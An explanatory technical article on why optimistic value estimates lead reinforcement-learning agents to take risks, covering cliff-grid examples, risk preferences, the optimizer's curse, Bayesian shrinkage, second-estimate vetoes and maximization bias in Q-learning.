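# How optimistic value estimates lead learned agents to take risks

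## What value estimates, optimism and risk-seeking mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, then take the action with the highest estimate. These estimates are often too high. Whether this matters for safety depends on which actions the agent overrates. If it overrates dangerous actions more than harmless ones, it will take risks that don't serve its goals, and to an observer it will seem to prefer risk.

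### A shortcut past a drop

*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) uses a three-by-three grid in which an agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The square between these corners is a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 10. The short route takes four steps and passes directly above the cliff, over a slippery square where the agent has a 20% chance of falling. A fall carries a penalty of 30 and puts the agent back at the start. The safe route goes along the top row, takes six steps and always has a total penalty of 60.

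The square on which the agent stands is its *state*, a move is an *action*, and the *reward* is the number that the agent receives after each move (here minus 10 for an ordinary step). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent tries to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from the present time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

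$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In this grid it is 0.95, which lowers the total penalty on the safe route from 60 to about 53. The arithmetic below omits discounting because it does not change which route is better.

The return can differ from one attempt to the next, so the agent needs an average in order to compare actions. The *Q-value* of action $a$ in state $s$ is the average return from taking that action and following policy $\pi$ afterwards:

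$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

An agent rarely knows this number, so it uses a *value estimate*, a prediction learned from experience. A *greedy* agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

On the short route, the agent's total reward is −40 if it never slips. Each fall subtracts another 50: 20 for two wasted steps and 30 for the fall itself. With a 20% chance of slipping, the agent falls 0.25 times on average before it gets across. From the start, the short route is therefore worth −52.5 and the safe route −60, so a greedy agent with accurate estimates takes the short route.

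### Optimism, risk-seeking and unsafe choice

That agent falls on one crossing in five, yet its value estimates are correct and it is not risk-seeking. It takes the ledge because the designers set the penalty for a fall at 30. If they had set it above 60, the same agent would have gone around.

An *unsafe choice* is an avoidable action that led the agent into a hazardous state, meaning a state from which a large or irreversible loss is likely or close, whatever the cause. One possible cause is a reward that penalizes the loss too little, and sometimes the designers knowingly accept the loss. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies for inspecting several objects in orbit, where some inspections offer a high reward but can fail. The policy that maximized average return had a 12.9% chance of ending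 with a net loss. A policy with a penalty on variance cut that chance to 7.5% but lowered expected value by about a quarter, and an operator could reasonably want either policy.

*Optimism*, by contrast, is an error. Value estimates are optimistic when they are on average higher than the true values, which most technical papers call overestimation. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) define it for a single estimate. $Q$ overestimates an action when $Q(s,a) > q_{\pi}(s,a)$, where $q_{\pi}$ is the true average return from taking that action and then following the agent's policy. To measure overestimation, they let the agent play complete episodes and compare its estimates with the returns that followed. The comparison has to cover many episodes because a single return can differ from the average. If an agent estimated −52.5 for the ledge and then got a return of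 −90 because it fell once, its estimate may still have been correct.

Some optimism is deliberate. Designers can add a bonus to the value estimates of actions the agent has seldom tried, so that it will try them. This is usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, warn against confusing it with overestimation. The bonus goes to actions the algorithm has marked as uncertain, whereas an overestimate appears after the agent has updated its values and isn't marked as doubtful.

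Given two actions with the same average return, a *risk-seeking* agent chooses the one whose outcomes vary more. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) uses the simplest case: one lever always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. By its definition, a risk-neutral algorithm eventually chooses the two equally often, while a risk-averse one chooses the sure lever more often. A risk-seeking algorithm would choose the gamble more often.

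The test needs options with equal averages, because an agent that picks the more variable of two unequal options may just be picking the better one. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) therefore tunes a cliff grid until the risky route and the detour earn about the same. The two learning methods it compares reached nearly equal average returns, 0.484 and 0.479, but the agent that learned from average return alone fell more often than the agent trained to avoid risk.

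Preference alone can move an agent to the edge. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, compute the best routes on a cliff grid whose probabilities the planner knows exactly, so there is nothing to misestimate. In place of the average return they maximize

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right]$$

where $X$ is the return and $\beta$ sets the attitude to risk. At $\beta = 0$ the formula is defined as the plain average. Positive values give more weight to the best outcomes and negative values to the worst. With $\beta$ at 10 the agent walks along the cliff, and at −5 it goes the long way round. At −10 it keeps so far from the edge that in one corner it no longer tries to reach the goal.

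Such a preference can greatly reduce the average return. In another of their examples, one action returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other returns 2 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0.02, yet the agent prefers the second action once $\beta$ passes about 3.9. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a grid world, where more risk-seeking settings raised the best-case return and lowered the average. The paper confusingly calls the measure that produces this behavior "optimistic", although the measure expresses a preference and involves no mistaken belief.

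An agent's route is poor evidence of its attitude to risk. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a cliff grid where the chance of slipping was 2% in the row nearest the edge, 80% in the middle row and zero in the top row. A risk-neutral learner favored the row by the edge, and someone who saw only that learner might well have called it reckless. Strongly risk-averse learners favored rows farther away.

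Optimism can also lead an agent to take the dangerous route. If the slippery square in the three-by-three grid throws the agent off 40% of the time, the short route costs 73.3 on average, and a risk-neutral agent should go round. But about one agent in five will cross three times in a row without falling. If such an agent concludes that the square is safe, it estimates the cost at 40 and keeps using the shortcut. Its preferences are risk-neutral, and it takes the dangerous route only because its estimate is wrong. Given the true slip chance, it would switch to the safe route, while a sufficiently risk-seeking agent would keep using the shortcut.

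### Estimation error and outcome spread

Even an agent that knows the slip chance exactly cannot tell whether it will fall on its next crossing. This real variation in what an action leads to is called *outcome spread*, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more data cannot reduce it. The agent may also be wrong about the slip chance. The gap between an estimate and the true value is *estimation error*, which more data can reduce. Doubt about the estimate is called epistemic uncertainty.

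If the true chance of slipping is 20%, an agent that estimates it by counting falls over 10 crossings will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. After 1,000 crossings, the typical error shrinks to a little over one point, but the chance of slipping on the next crossing is still 20%. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asks, for any danger, whether the agent can avoid it once it fully understands the world, or whether some actions will always have a chance of backfiring.

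Many hazards involve both uncertainty that more training data can reduce and uncertainty that it can't. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) uses a larger cliff grid with four kinds of weather. In clear weather, the short path along the bottom is fairly safe. In each of the three icy regimes, slipping becomes more likely near the cliff, and a detour is often better. The agent does not observe the regime and has to infer the dangerous stretch from noisy weather readings. More training data can teach it which readings go with which regime. But the readings for neighboring icy regimes overlap, so the agent would remain somewhat unsure however long it trained, and the slipping itself would still be random.

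The Q-value averages over the spread of outcomes. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) points out that two actions with quite different outcomes can therefore become indistinguishable if their averages match. The definition of the Q-value also leaves out estimation error. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the standard objective as a risk-neutral average that does not explicitly account for what the agent does not know. A greedy choice gives an estimate of −40 the same weight whether it rests on three crossings or three thousand.

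A designer can set the agent's attitude to either kind of uncertainty, chance or ignorance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) does this with a utility function, a curve that converts returns into the quantity the agent maximizes. A curve that bends upwards makes the agent risk-seeking, and one that bends downwards makes it risk-averse. The curve governs the agent's attitude to chance when it is applied to the return of each attempt, and its attitude to ignorance when it is applied to the average return under each possible version of the environment. An agent could therefore accept a well-understood gamble and still avoid a ledge it had hardly tried.

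*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it treats a learned distribution of outcomes as a measure of its own uncertainty. For example, after ten thousand pulls of the lever that pays 1 or −1, the outcomes are as spread out as ever, but the agent knows their average almost exactly. An agent that mistook the spread for its own uncertainty would keep testing the lever even though it had almost nothing left to learn.

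### Equal errors, unequal errors and thresholds

Optimistic estimates don't always change what an agent does. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the same action still has the highest estimate, so van Hasselt and colleagues don't expect uniform overestimation to make the policy worse. In the original grid, with its 20% slip chance, adding 20 to the estimates for both routes raises them from −52.5 and −60 to −32.5 and −40, and the agent still chooses the same route.

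This holds only when the agent compares estimates with each other. Suppose it can also decline the task at a fixed cost of 45. With accurate estimates it declines, because both routes cost more. If it overestimates each route's value by 20, it sets off across the ledge, because the error affects the routes but not the cost of declining. The same problem arises when an agent checks predicted safety costs against a fixed limit, except that the dangerous error there is an estimate that is too low.

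Unequal errors can reorder the options themselves. Write $e(a)$ for the error on action $a$, and suppose that action $a$ is truly better than action $b$. A greedy agent picks $b$ when

$$e(b) - e(a) > Q(a) - Q(b)$$

that is, when the difference between the errors exceeds the true gap. The size of either error alone does not settle it.

In a worked example from artint.info's *On-Policy Learning*, an agent in a small grid world can first go up or right. Going up leads to a state where it may receive a reward of −100, as lecture slides from UBC (2021) explain. The risk there is small for an agent that always makes its best move, but larger for one that sometimes moves at random to explore. The table gives the value of each first move at three rates of exploration, and how much an exploring agent would overrate the move if it used the values for no exploration.

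| Share of random moves | Value of up | Value of right | Overrating of up | Overrating of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.28 | 19.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 13.95 | 13.04 | 9.33 | 6.44 |
| 20% | 7.90 | 9.27 | 15.38 | 10.21 |

At 10%, the errors are large and unequal, but up is the better move, so the agent loses nothing from them. At 20%, right is better by 1.37, but the error on up exceeds the error on right by 5.17, so the agent goes up, towards the possible −100.

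An unequal error can also push an agent in a good direction. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) let an agent choose between a certain reward of 0 and a region with eight actions, each paying a random amount around the same average. The overestimates arise in the random region and draw the agent there. When the average was above zero, Q-learning, a standard algorithm whose estimates run high, found the best policy fastest. When the average was below zero, every method they compared still found the best policy, but a variant with lower estimates found it fastest.

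When an agent chooses between actions in one state, only the errors in its value estimates for those actions affect the choice. Errors that differ between states affect the choice one step earlier, because the value of an action depends on the value of the state it leads to. For example, if the agent overrates a ledge, the path towards it looks better too.

In practice, the errors do differ. van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to noise-free true values at a limited number of states, and the estimates were less accurate where the sampled states were further apart. An agent that has mostly kept away from a cliff edge has few samples there, so its largest errors may be where a mistake does the most harm. Those errors can be too low or too high. The agent tends to avoid actions it underrates and may well choose ones it overrates, so the chosen option is on average worse than its estimate,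 even when the estimates as a whole are unbiased. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*.

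## Why picking the highest of several noisy estimates favors uncertain options

Suppose an agent has three options, each worth exactly 0. It estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is unbiased. But the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, even though that option is still worth 0.

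Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, use this case to introduce the effect to decision analysts. They call the average gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the chosen option the expected disappointment. It grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations of the errors for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 30 options it is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Because the gap is proportional to the standard deviation, doubling the size of the errors doubles the expected disappointment.

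### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

The general proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two comparisons. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the option the agent chooses and $b$ the option that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so $V_c \geq V_b$. The best option has the highest true value, so $\mu_c \leq \mu_b$. Together these give

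$$V_c - \mu_c \;\geq\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The right-hand side is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average is at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that this average is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. The proof doesn't require normal errors, independent errors or options of equal value.

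Oil companies ran into a version of this problem decades earlier. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, trace the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers who claimed in 1971 that companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases bought at auction. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder, so the winner is usually a company that overestimated it. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, found that this winner's curse gets worse as the item's value becomes more uncertain and as more bidders compete. Kagel and Levin report that people who had learned to avoid the curse against a few rivals suffered from it again when they faced more.

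The same arithmetic applies to an auction, where many bidders estimate the value of one item, and to a decision maker who estimates the values of many options. Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in organizations in 1984, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term for the difference between what a decision maker expected and what happened. Q-learning picks the highest estimate at every training step, which causes maximization bias.

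### Options that differ, and errors that they share

Three options of equal value are close to a worst case, because their estimates differ only because of noise. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with unit errors. As the gap widens, the agent picks the best option more often and is disappointed less. A mistake in their simulation made the published disappointment figures too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

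| Gap $\Delta$ | Chance of picking the best option | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a gap of 1, the true disappointment is more than twice the published figure. The published figures instead match how far the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly *best* option. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies choose between versions of a product after an experiment, shows that the two quantities differ by exactly the *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. At a gap of 1, the winning estimate is on average 0.22 above the value of the best option, and the chosen option is worth 0.32 less than the best, so the disappointment is 0.54.

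Errors that the options share cause less overestimation. Smith and Winkler take two options of equal value whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the agent then overestimates the option it picks. If both estimates always err in the same direction, that chance is 50%, and the agent isn't disappointed on average. Shared errors are fairly common in practice. For example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there.

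### A safe option among hazardous ones

In the examples so far, every option had an error of the same size. But an agent deciding whether to take a risk often knows the safe option well and the hazardous ones poorly, so its errors are larger for the hazardous ones.

Suppose that a safe option is known to be worth 0. There are also $k$ hazardous options, each truly worth −1, which the agent estimates with independent unit normal errors. A hazardous option looks better than the safe one if its error is above 1. The chance that a single error stays below 1 is 0.841, so the chance that all $k$ of them do is $0.841^k$. The agent therefore takes a hazardous option with probability

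$$1 - 0.841^k$$

The table gives this probability for three values of $k$. It also shows the average estimated value and average true value of the option the agent chooses, counting the safe option as 0.

| Hazardous options | Chance of taking one | Average estimate of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.59 | −0.82 |

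With ten hazardous options, the agent expects to gain more than 0.5 units per decision but loses more than 0.8 on average. Each estimate is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the agent has more chances to greatly overestimate a hazardous option. If all the hazardous options shared the same error, the chance of choosing one would stay at 16% however many there were.

Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of what the decisions are worth, and that the decisions themselves need not be bad. This is right when every estimate is equally reliable and the agent has no other information, since the option with the highest estimate is then still the best bet. In the example here, the decision is also bad, because the agent compares a number it knows exactly with noisy estimates as if they were equally reliable.

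When only one option has a noisy estimate, more noise moves the agent's choice towards a coin flip, which doesn't always favor that option. Suppose the agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a single hazardous one. If the hazardous option is also truly worth 0, its estimate is above zero half the time, so the agent chooses it half the time, however noisy the estimate is. If it is truly worth −1, more noise makes the agent choose it more often. The agent chooses it 2% of the time when the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% at 1 and 31% at 2, but never more than 50% at any noise level. If it is truly worth +1, more noise makes the agent choose it less often, with rates of 98%, 84% and 69% at the same three standard deviations.

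Picking the highest estimate creates a real bias towards noisy options only when there are at least three options. This happens when several noisy options compete with a safe one. If four noisy options and the safe one are all worth 0, the agent picks a noisy one 94% of the time. It also happens when one option's estimate has a larger error than the rest. If one option is noisy, the other nine have known values, and all ten are worth the same, the agent picks the noisy one half the time, compared with 10% if it chose evenly among them.

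Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the reverse case, an auction in which one of ten bidders knows the item's exact value and bids it. That bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Arbuzov also lists a known pattern in which the smallest units in a ranking fill both the top and the bottom because their averages are the noisiest. A greedy agent acts only on the top of its ranking, so the underestimates at the bottom don't offset the overestimates at the top. The same holds for systems that score many candidates and keep the best, including some built on language models.

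### When a preference for noise becomes risk-seeking

Choosing an option with a noisy estimate is not yet risk-seeking, because the noise is estimation error and not outcome spread. But when an agent estimates values by averaging past outcomes, the two usually go together. If the outcomes of an option have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the agent has tried it $n$ times, the standard deviation of its estimation error is

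$$s = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the same number of trials, an option with ten times the outcome spread has ten times the error.

Suppose an agent chooses among eight levers that all pay 0 on average. The payouts have a standard deviation of 1 for four narrow levers and 10 for four wide ones. After 25 pulls of each lever, the standard error of the average payout is 0.2 for the narrow levers and 2 for the wide ones. If the agent then picks the lever with the highest average so far, it will pick a wide one about 91% of the time. The agent has no preference for risk and only maximizes its estimate of the average, but its choices are risk-seeking by the usual test.

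More data would not change this. After 2,500 pulls of each lever, all the errors are a tenth as large as before, but the wide levers' errors are still ten times as large as the narrow levers', so the figure stays at 91%. Favoring the wide levers doesn't lower the agent's average payoff, since all the levers pay the same on average. But it exposes the agent to a much wider spread of outcomes, which could matter a great deal if some of them are irreversible.

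More data does help when the options with more variable outcomes are worse on average. Suppose that outcomes for each of the four hazardous options in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 10 around their average of −1. After 25 trials of each, the agent chooses a hazardous option 77% of the time. After 100 trials of each, the error in each estimate is 1, as in the table, and the agent chooses a hazardous option 50% of the time. After 400 trials of each, that falls to 9%. The agent would therefore learn to avoid the hazardous options most of the time, but only after trying each one hundreds of times.

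### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value, and to combine it with what the decision maker believed beforehand. Suppose that before seeing any estimate the agent believes that the true value $\mu$ of an option follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. This belief is the *prior*. The estimate $V$ equals $\mu$ plus a normal error with standard deviation $s$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $\mu$ after seeing $V$ is proportional to

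$$\exp\left(-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\mu$, so the new distribution is also normal, and its mean lies where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{V-\mu}{s^2} = \frac{\mu-m}{\tau^2}$$

and solving for $\mu$ gives the *posterior mean*

$$\hat{\mu} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

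This is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The noisier the estimate, the more it shrinks towards the prior mean. With $\tau = 1$, an estimate whose error has standard deviation 1 ends up half as far from the prior mean as it started, and one whose error has standard deviation 3 ends up a tenth as far.

If the prior is right, an agent that picks the option with the highest posterior mean gets, on average, the value it expected. An option's posterior mean is the average true value of options with the same evidence, and the agent's choice depends only on that evidence, so choosing adds no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that options chosen this way are worth at least as much on average as those with the highest raw estimates. Any gain comes from cases where the posterior means rank the options differently than the raw estimates do. If all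 the options have the same prior and equally large errors, shrinkage lowers the highest estimate but doesn't change which option is chosen.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good example of how noise can change which option looks best. Ten boxes contain gold coins. One holds exactly 50. Each of the other nine is labeled with its true contents plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The labels range from 36 to 60, so the box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins.

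Someone who doesn't know this can still estimate a prior from the nine numbers, a method called *empirical Bayes*. In the version that Berman and colleagues describe, the prior mean is the average of the estimates, here 48.6, and the prior variance is the variance of the estimates minus the part due to error. The nine numbers have a variance of 71.5 and the dice account for 66.5 of it, so the prior variance is 5 and $\alpha$ is about 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 therefore shrinks to 49.4, just below the certain 50. With so few boxes, the estimate of the prior variance is rough, as Berman and colleagues warn.

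The correction needs probability distributions, and Ben-Haim fairly asks, "Where do you get these pdf's?" The result depends heavily on the prior. In the safe-against-hazardous example, the agent takes a hazardous option if its posterior mean is above 0. With unit errors, this happens when the raw estimate exceeds $-m/\tau^2$. The table shows the effect of different priors when there are four hazardous options, each truly worth −1. The last column shows the effect of the same prior on a single unfamiliar option that is truly worth +1.

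| Prior for the unfamiliar options | Raw estimate needed | Chance of taking one of four bad options | Chance of taking one good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 3 | 0.11 | 44% | 81% |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| Mean −3, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 0.01% | 2% |

A prior centered on the value of the safe option halves every estimate without moving any across zero, so it makes the agent less optimistic but no safer. A prior that is too wide has almost no effect. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests this is the usual mistake, since people who know little about the options tend to choose a wide prior. A prior that is too pessimistic keeps the agent safe but makes it reject nearly every worthwhile option.

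Tests on real decisions suggest that even a rough prior can improve the estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) used 167 experiments that Meta had run and later repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage brought the estimates about 12% closer to the repeated results. In the paper's simulations, a correct prior entirely removed the bias among selected experiments. But when a few true effects were far larger than the normal prior allowed for, shrinkage could be worse than no correction, because it lowered the estimates for real successes as well as lucky ones.

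Their own method shrinks extreme estimates less and brought the Meta estimates about 21% closer. That change could be dangerous for a greedy agent because it assumes the agent knows how large its errors can be. If a much larger error than expected produces an extreme estimate, the method leaves that estimate almost unchanged, and the agent will act on it.

### Estimating the winner a second time

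Another remedy, which needs no prior, is to pick the option with the highest estimate and then estimate its value again from new data. The error in the first estimate helped get the option picked, but the error in the second did not affect the choice, so the new estimate is unbiased.

This corrects the value the agent reports but doesn't by itself correct its choice. In the example with four hazardous options, the agent still takes one of them half the time, though it estimates that option's value more accurately. Berman and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that regret depends only on which option the decision maker selects. Splitting a fixed amount of data between choosing and checking can even make the choice worse, because estimates from each part are noisier than estimates from all the data. If the agent chooses with half the data, its errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$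 and it takes a hazardous option 67% of the time.

The second estimate makes the agent safer if the agent uses it to veto the choice, taking the winning option only if its new estimate is also above 0 and otherwise taking the safe one. If the new estimate is as accurate as the first, a hazardous option passes this check with probability 0.159. The chance of taking a hazardous option then falls from 50% to 8% when there are four of them, and from 82% to 13% when there are ten. Even if the agent has to split its data between the two estimates, the veto lowers the chance with four hazardous options from 67% to 16%.

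The result also depends on what the agent does after a veto. If it goes down its list and tests the next hazardous option that looked better than the safe one, the figure for four options rises only a little, to 10%. For ten options it rises from 13% to 22%, because each new test is another chance for a lucky error. Vetoes also reject some good options. A single option truly worth +1 passes one test 84% of the time but passes two only 71%.

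All these figures assume that the second error is independent of the first, which new data alone does not guarantee. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the veto reduces the 50% only to about 20%, and if they are identical, it has no effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how errors can be correlated when an organization chooses a policy with one predictive model and evaluates it with a second model trained on separate data. Both models may be wrong in the same way, for example because their training pulls predictions towards zero wherever data is scarce. The optimization then favors decisions that both models overrate.

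In one simulation of matching refugees to cities, no policy could do better than random placement. Evaluating policies with predictive models still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, and the estimates were stable. An agent that took this stability as a sign of accuracy would have no reason to reject its choice.

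## How Q-learning builds overestimates and what double estimators change

Q-learning trains its estimate for an earlier action on the highest of several noisy estimates. That maximum tends to be too high, which leads to the expected disappointment Smith and Winkler described, and the agent learns the overestimate as part of the earlier action's value.

### One update, step by step

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one estimate:

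$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the *target*, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. The agent hasn't yet seen the rest of the return, so it uses one of its own estimates instead, which is called *bootstrapping*.

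Suppose $s'$ offers four actions, all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates for them are 0.9, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.1. The errors average zero, but the update uses only the highest estimate, 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no immediate reward, the target is 0.855, although the action that led to $s'$ is truly worth 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for that action rises from 0 to about 0.09. If the four errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the target is too high by 0.98 on average.

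This is *maximization bias*. As van Hasselt explained in *Double Q-learning* (2010), Q-learning uses the highest estimate as a stand-in for the highest true average, and the two differ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a} Q(s',a)\right] \geq \max_{a} \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a)\right]$$

The agent later uses the raised estimate in the target for the action before it, so the bias spreads to earlier actions. Suppose every state along a route has four equally good actions, and the agent makes fresh errors of the same size in each state. If the estimates in one state are too high by $b$ on average, those one step earlier are too high by $\gamma(b + 1.03)$. The overestimate is then 0.98 one step back, 1.9 two steps back and 7.9 ten steps back, and it levels off near 20. With $\gamma = 0.6$ it would level off at 1.5.

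Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured the effect in a three-by-three grid. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or 10 at random, and reaching the goal gave 5. The starting state's true value was 0.36, but Q-learning estimated it at about 14.75. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.6 cut the overestimate to 1.25, though it also changed the task by giving later rewards less weight. A small, constant step size cut the overestimate to about 0.1 without changing the task.

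If the agent stores every estimate separately in a table, the bias can eventually disappear. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) gives the standard conditions for Q-learning to reach the true values. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Its step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, which is true if the $n$th step size is $1/n$. An agent that has to avoid irreversible losses can't meet the first condition. A neural network doesn't store its estimates separately, so an update for one state can introduce errors in others.

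### How much bias a given error causes

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified overestimation as a main reason why Q-learning often failed when researchers combined it with neural networks and similar methods. They assumed that the estimates have random errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $m$ actions of equal value and independent errors, the target is too high by an average of

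$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

They also derived conditions under which this bias should make learning fail. A simple version of the argument uses a task that pays 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. With accurate estimates, the value of a state falls by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from the goal, so the agent can find its way by moving to states with higher values. The last move before the goal is worth 1. With the bias, the move before that looks as if it is worth $\gamma(1+c)$, where $c = \epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. If this is at least 1, values no longer fall with distance and the agent loses its guide. That happens when

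$$\epsilon \geq \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{m+1}{m-1}$$

With five actions, errors of up to 0.17 are enough when $\gamma = 0.9$, and errors of up to 0.015 are enough when $\gamma = 0.99$, so agents that plan far ahead are much more vulnerable. The calculation assumes that all actions in a state are equally good, which makes the bias as large as possible, so in most real tasks the agent could tolerate larger errors.

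Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Like Thrun and Schwartz's formula, it assumes that all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value $V$. The errors must add up to zero across the actions and have an average square of $C > 0$, but they needn't be independent or even random. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \geq V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

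To prove the bound, let $x$ be the largest error. At most $m-1$ errors are positive, so they add up to at most $(m-1)x$, and the negative errors must cancel them exactly. The squares of the positive errors therefore add up to at most $(m-1)x^2$ and those of the negative errors to at most $(m-1)^2x^2$, so all the squares together add up to at most $m(m-1)x^2$. This limit must be at least $mC$, which gives the bound.

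With five actions and $C = 1$, the highest estimate must be at least 0.5 too high. It is exactly 0.5 too high when the agent overrates four actions by 0.5 and underrates the fifth by 2. That pattern is unusual; independent normal errors of the same size would give an average overestimate of 1.16. With more actions, this lower bound shrinks, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the typical overestimate grows.

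A more flexible model doesn't necessarily reduce overestimation. In a curve-fitting test, the more flexible curve passed through every sampled value but was less accurate between them, and it led to more overestimation.

### A losing move that looks good

Lan and colleagues give their agent a choice between a certain reward of 0 and a region with eight actions whose rewards are random, which they adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. *Balanced Q-learning* (Karimpanal, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, and going left leads to the eight actions, each of which gives a reward between −1.1 and 0.9. Going left is therefore worth −0.1 on average, so the agent should go right.

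The agent values moving left at the highest of its eight action estimates. If each estimate is the average of the rewards seen so far, then after 10 tries of each action there is a 94% chance that at least one estimate is above zero, which makes left look better. The chance is still 61% after 50 tries of each action and 29% after 100, and it falls to 6% after 200, which takes 1,600 visits to the losing region.

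In the experiment, the agent made a random move 10% of the time, so it would have gone left 5% of the time even with perfect estimates. Over 500 trials, Q-learning's share of left moves peaked early and came close to 5% only after around 4,000 episodes. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-learning* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2020) reports the same early preference for the losing side in a similar problem with normally distributed rewards.

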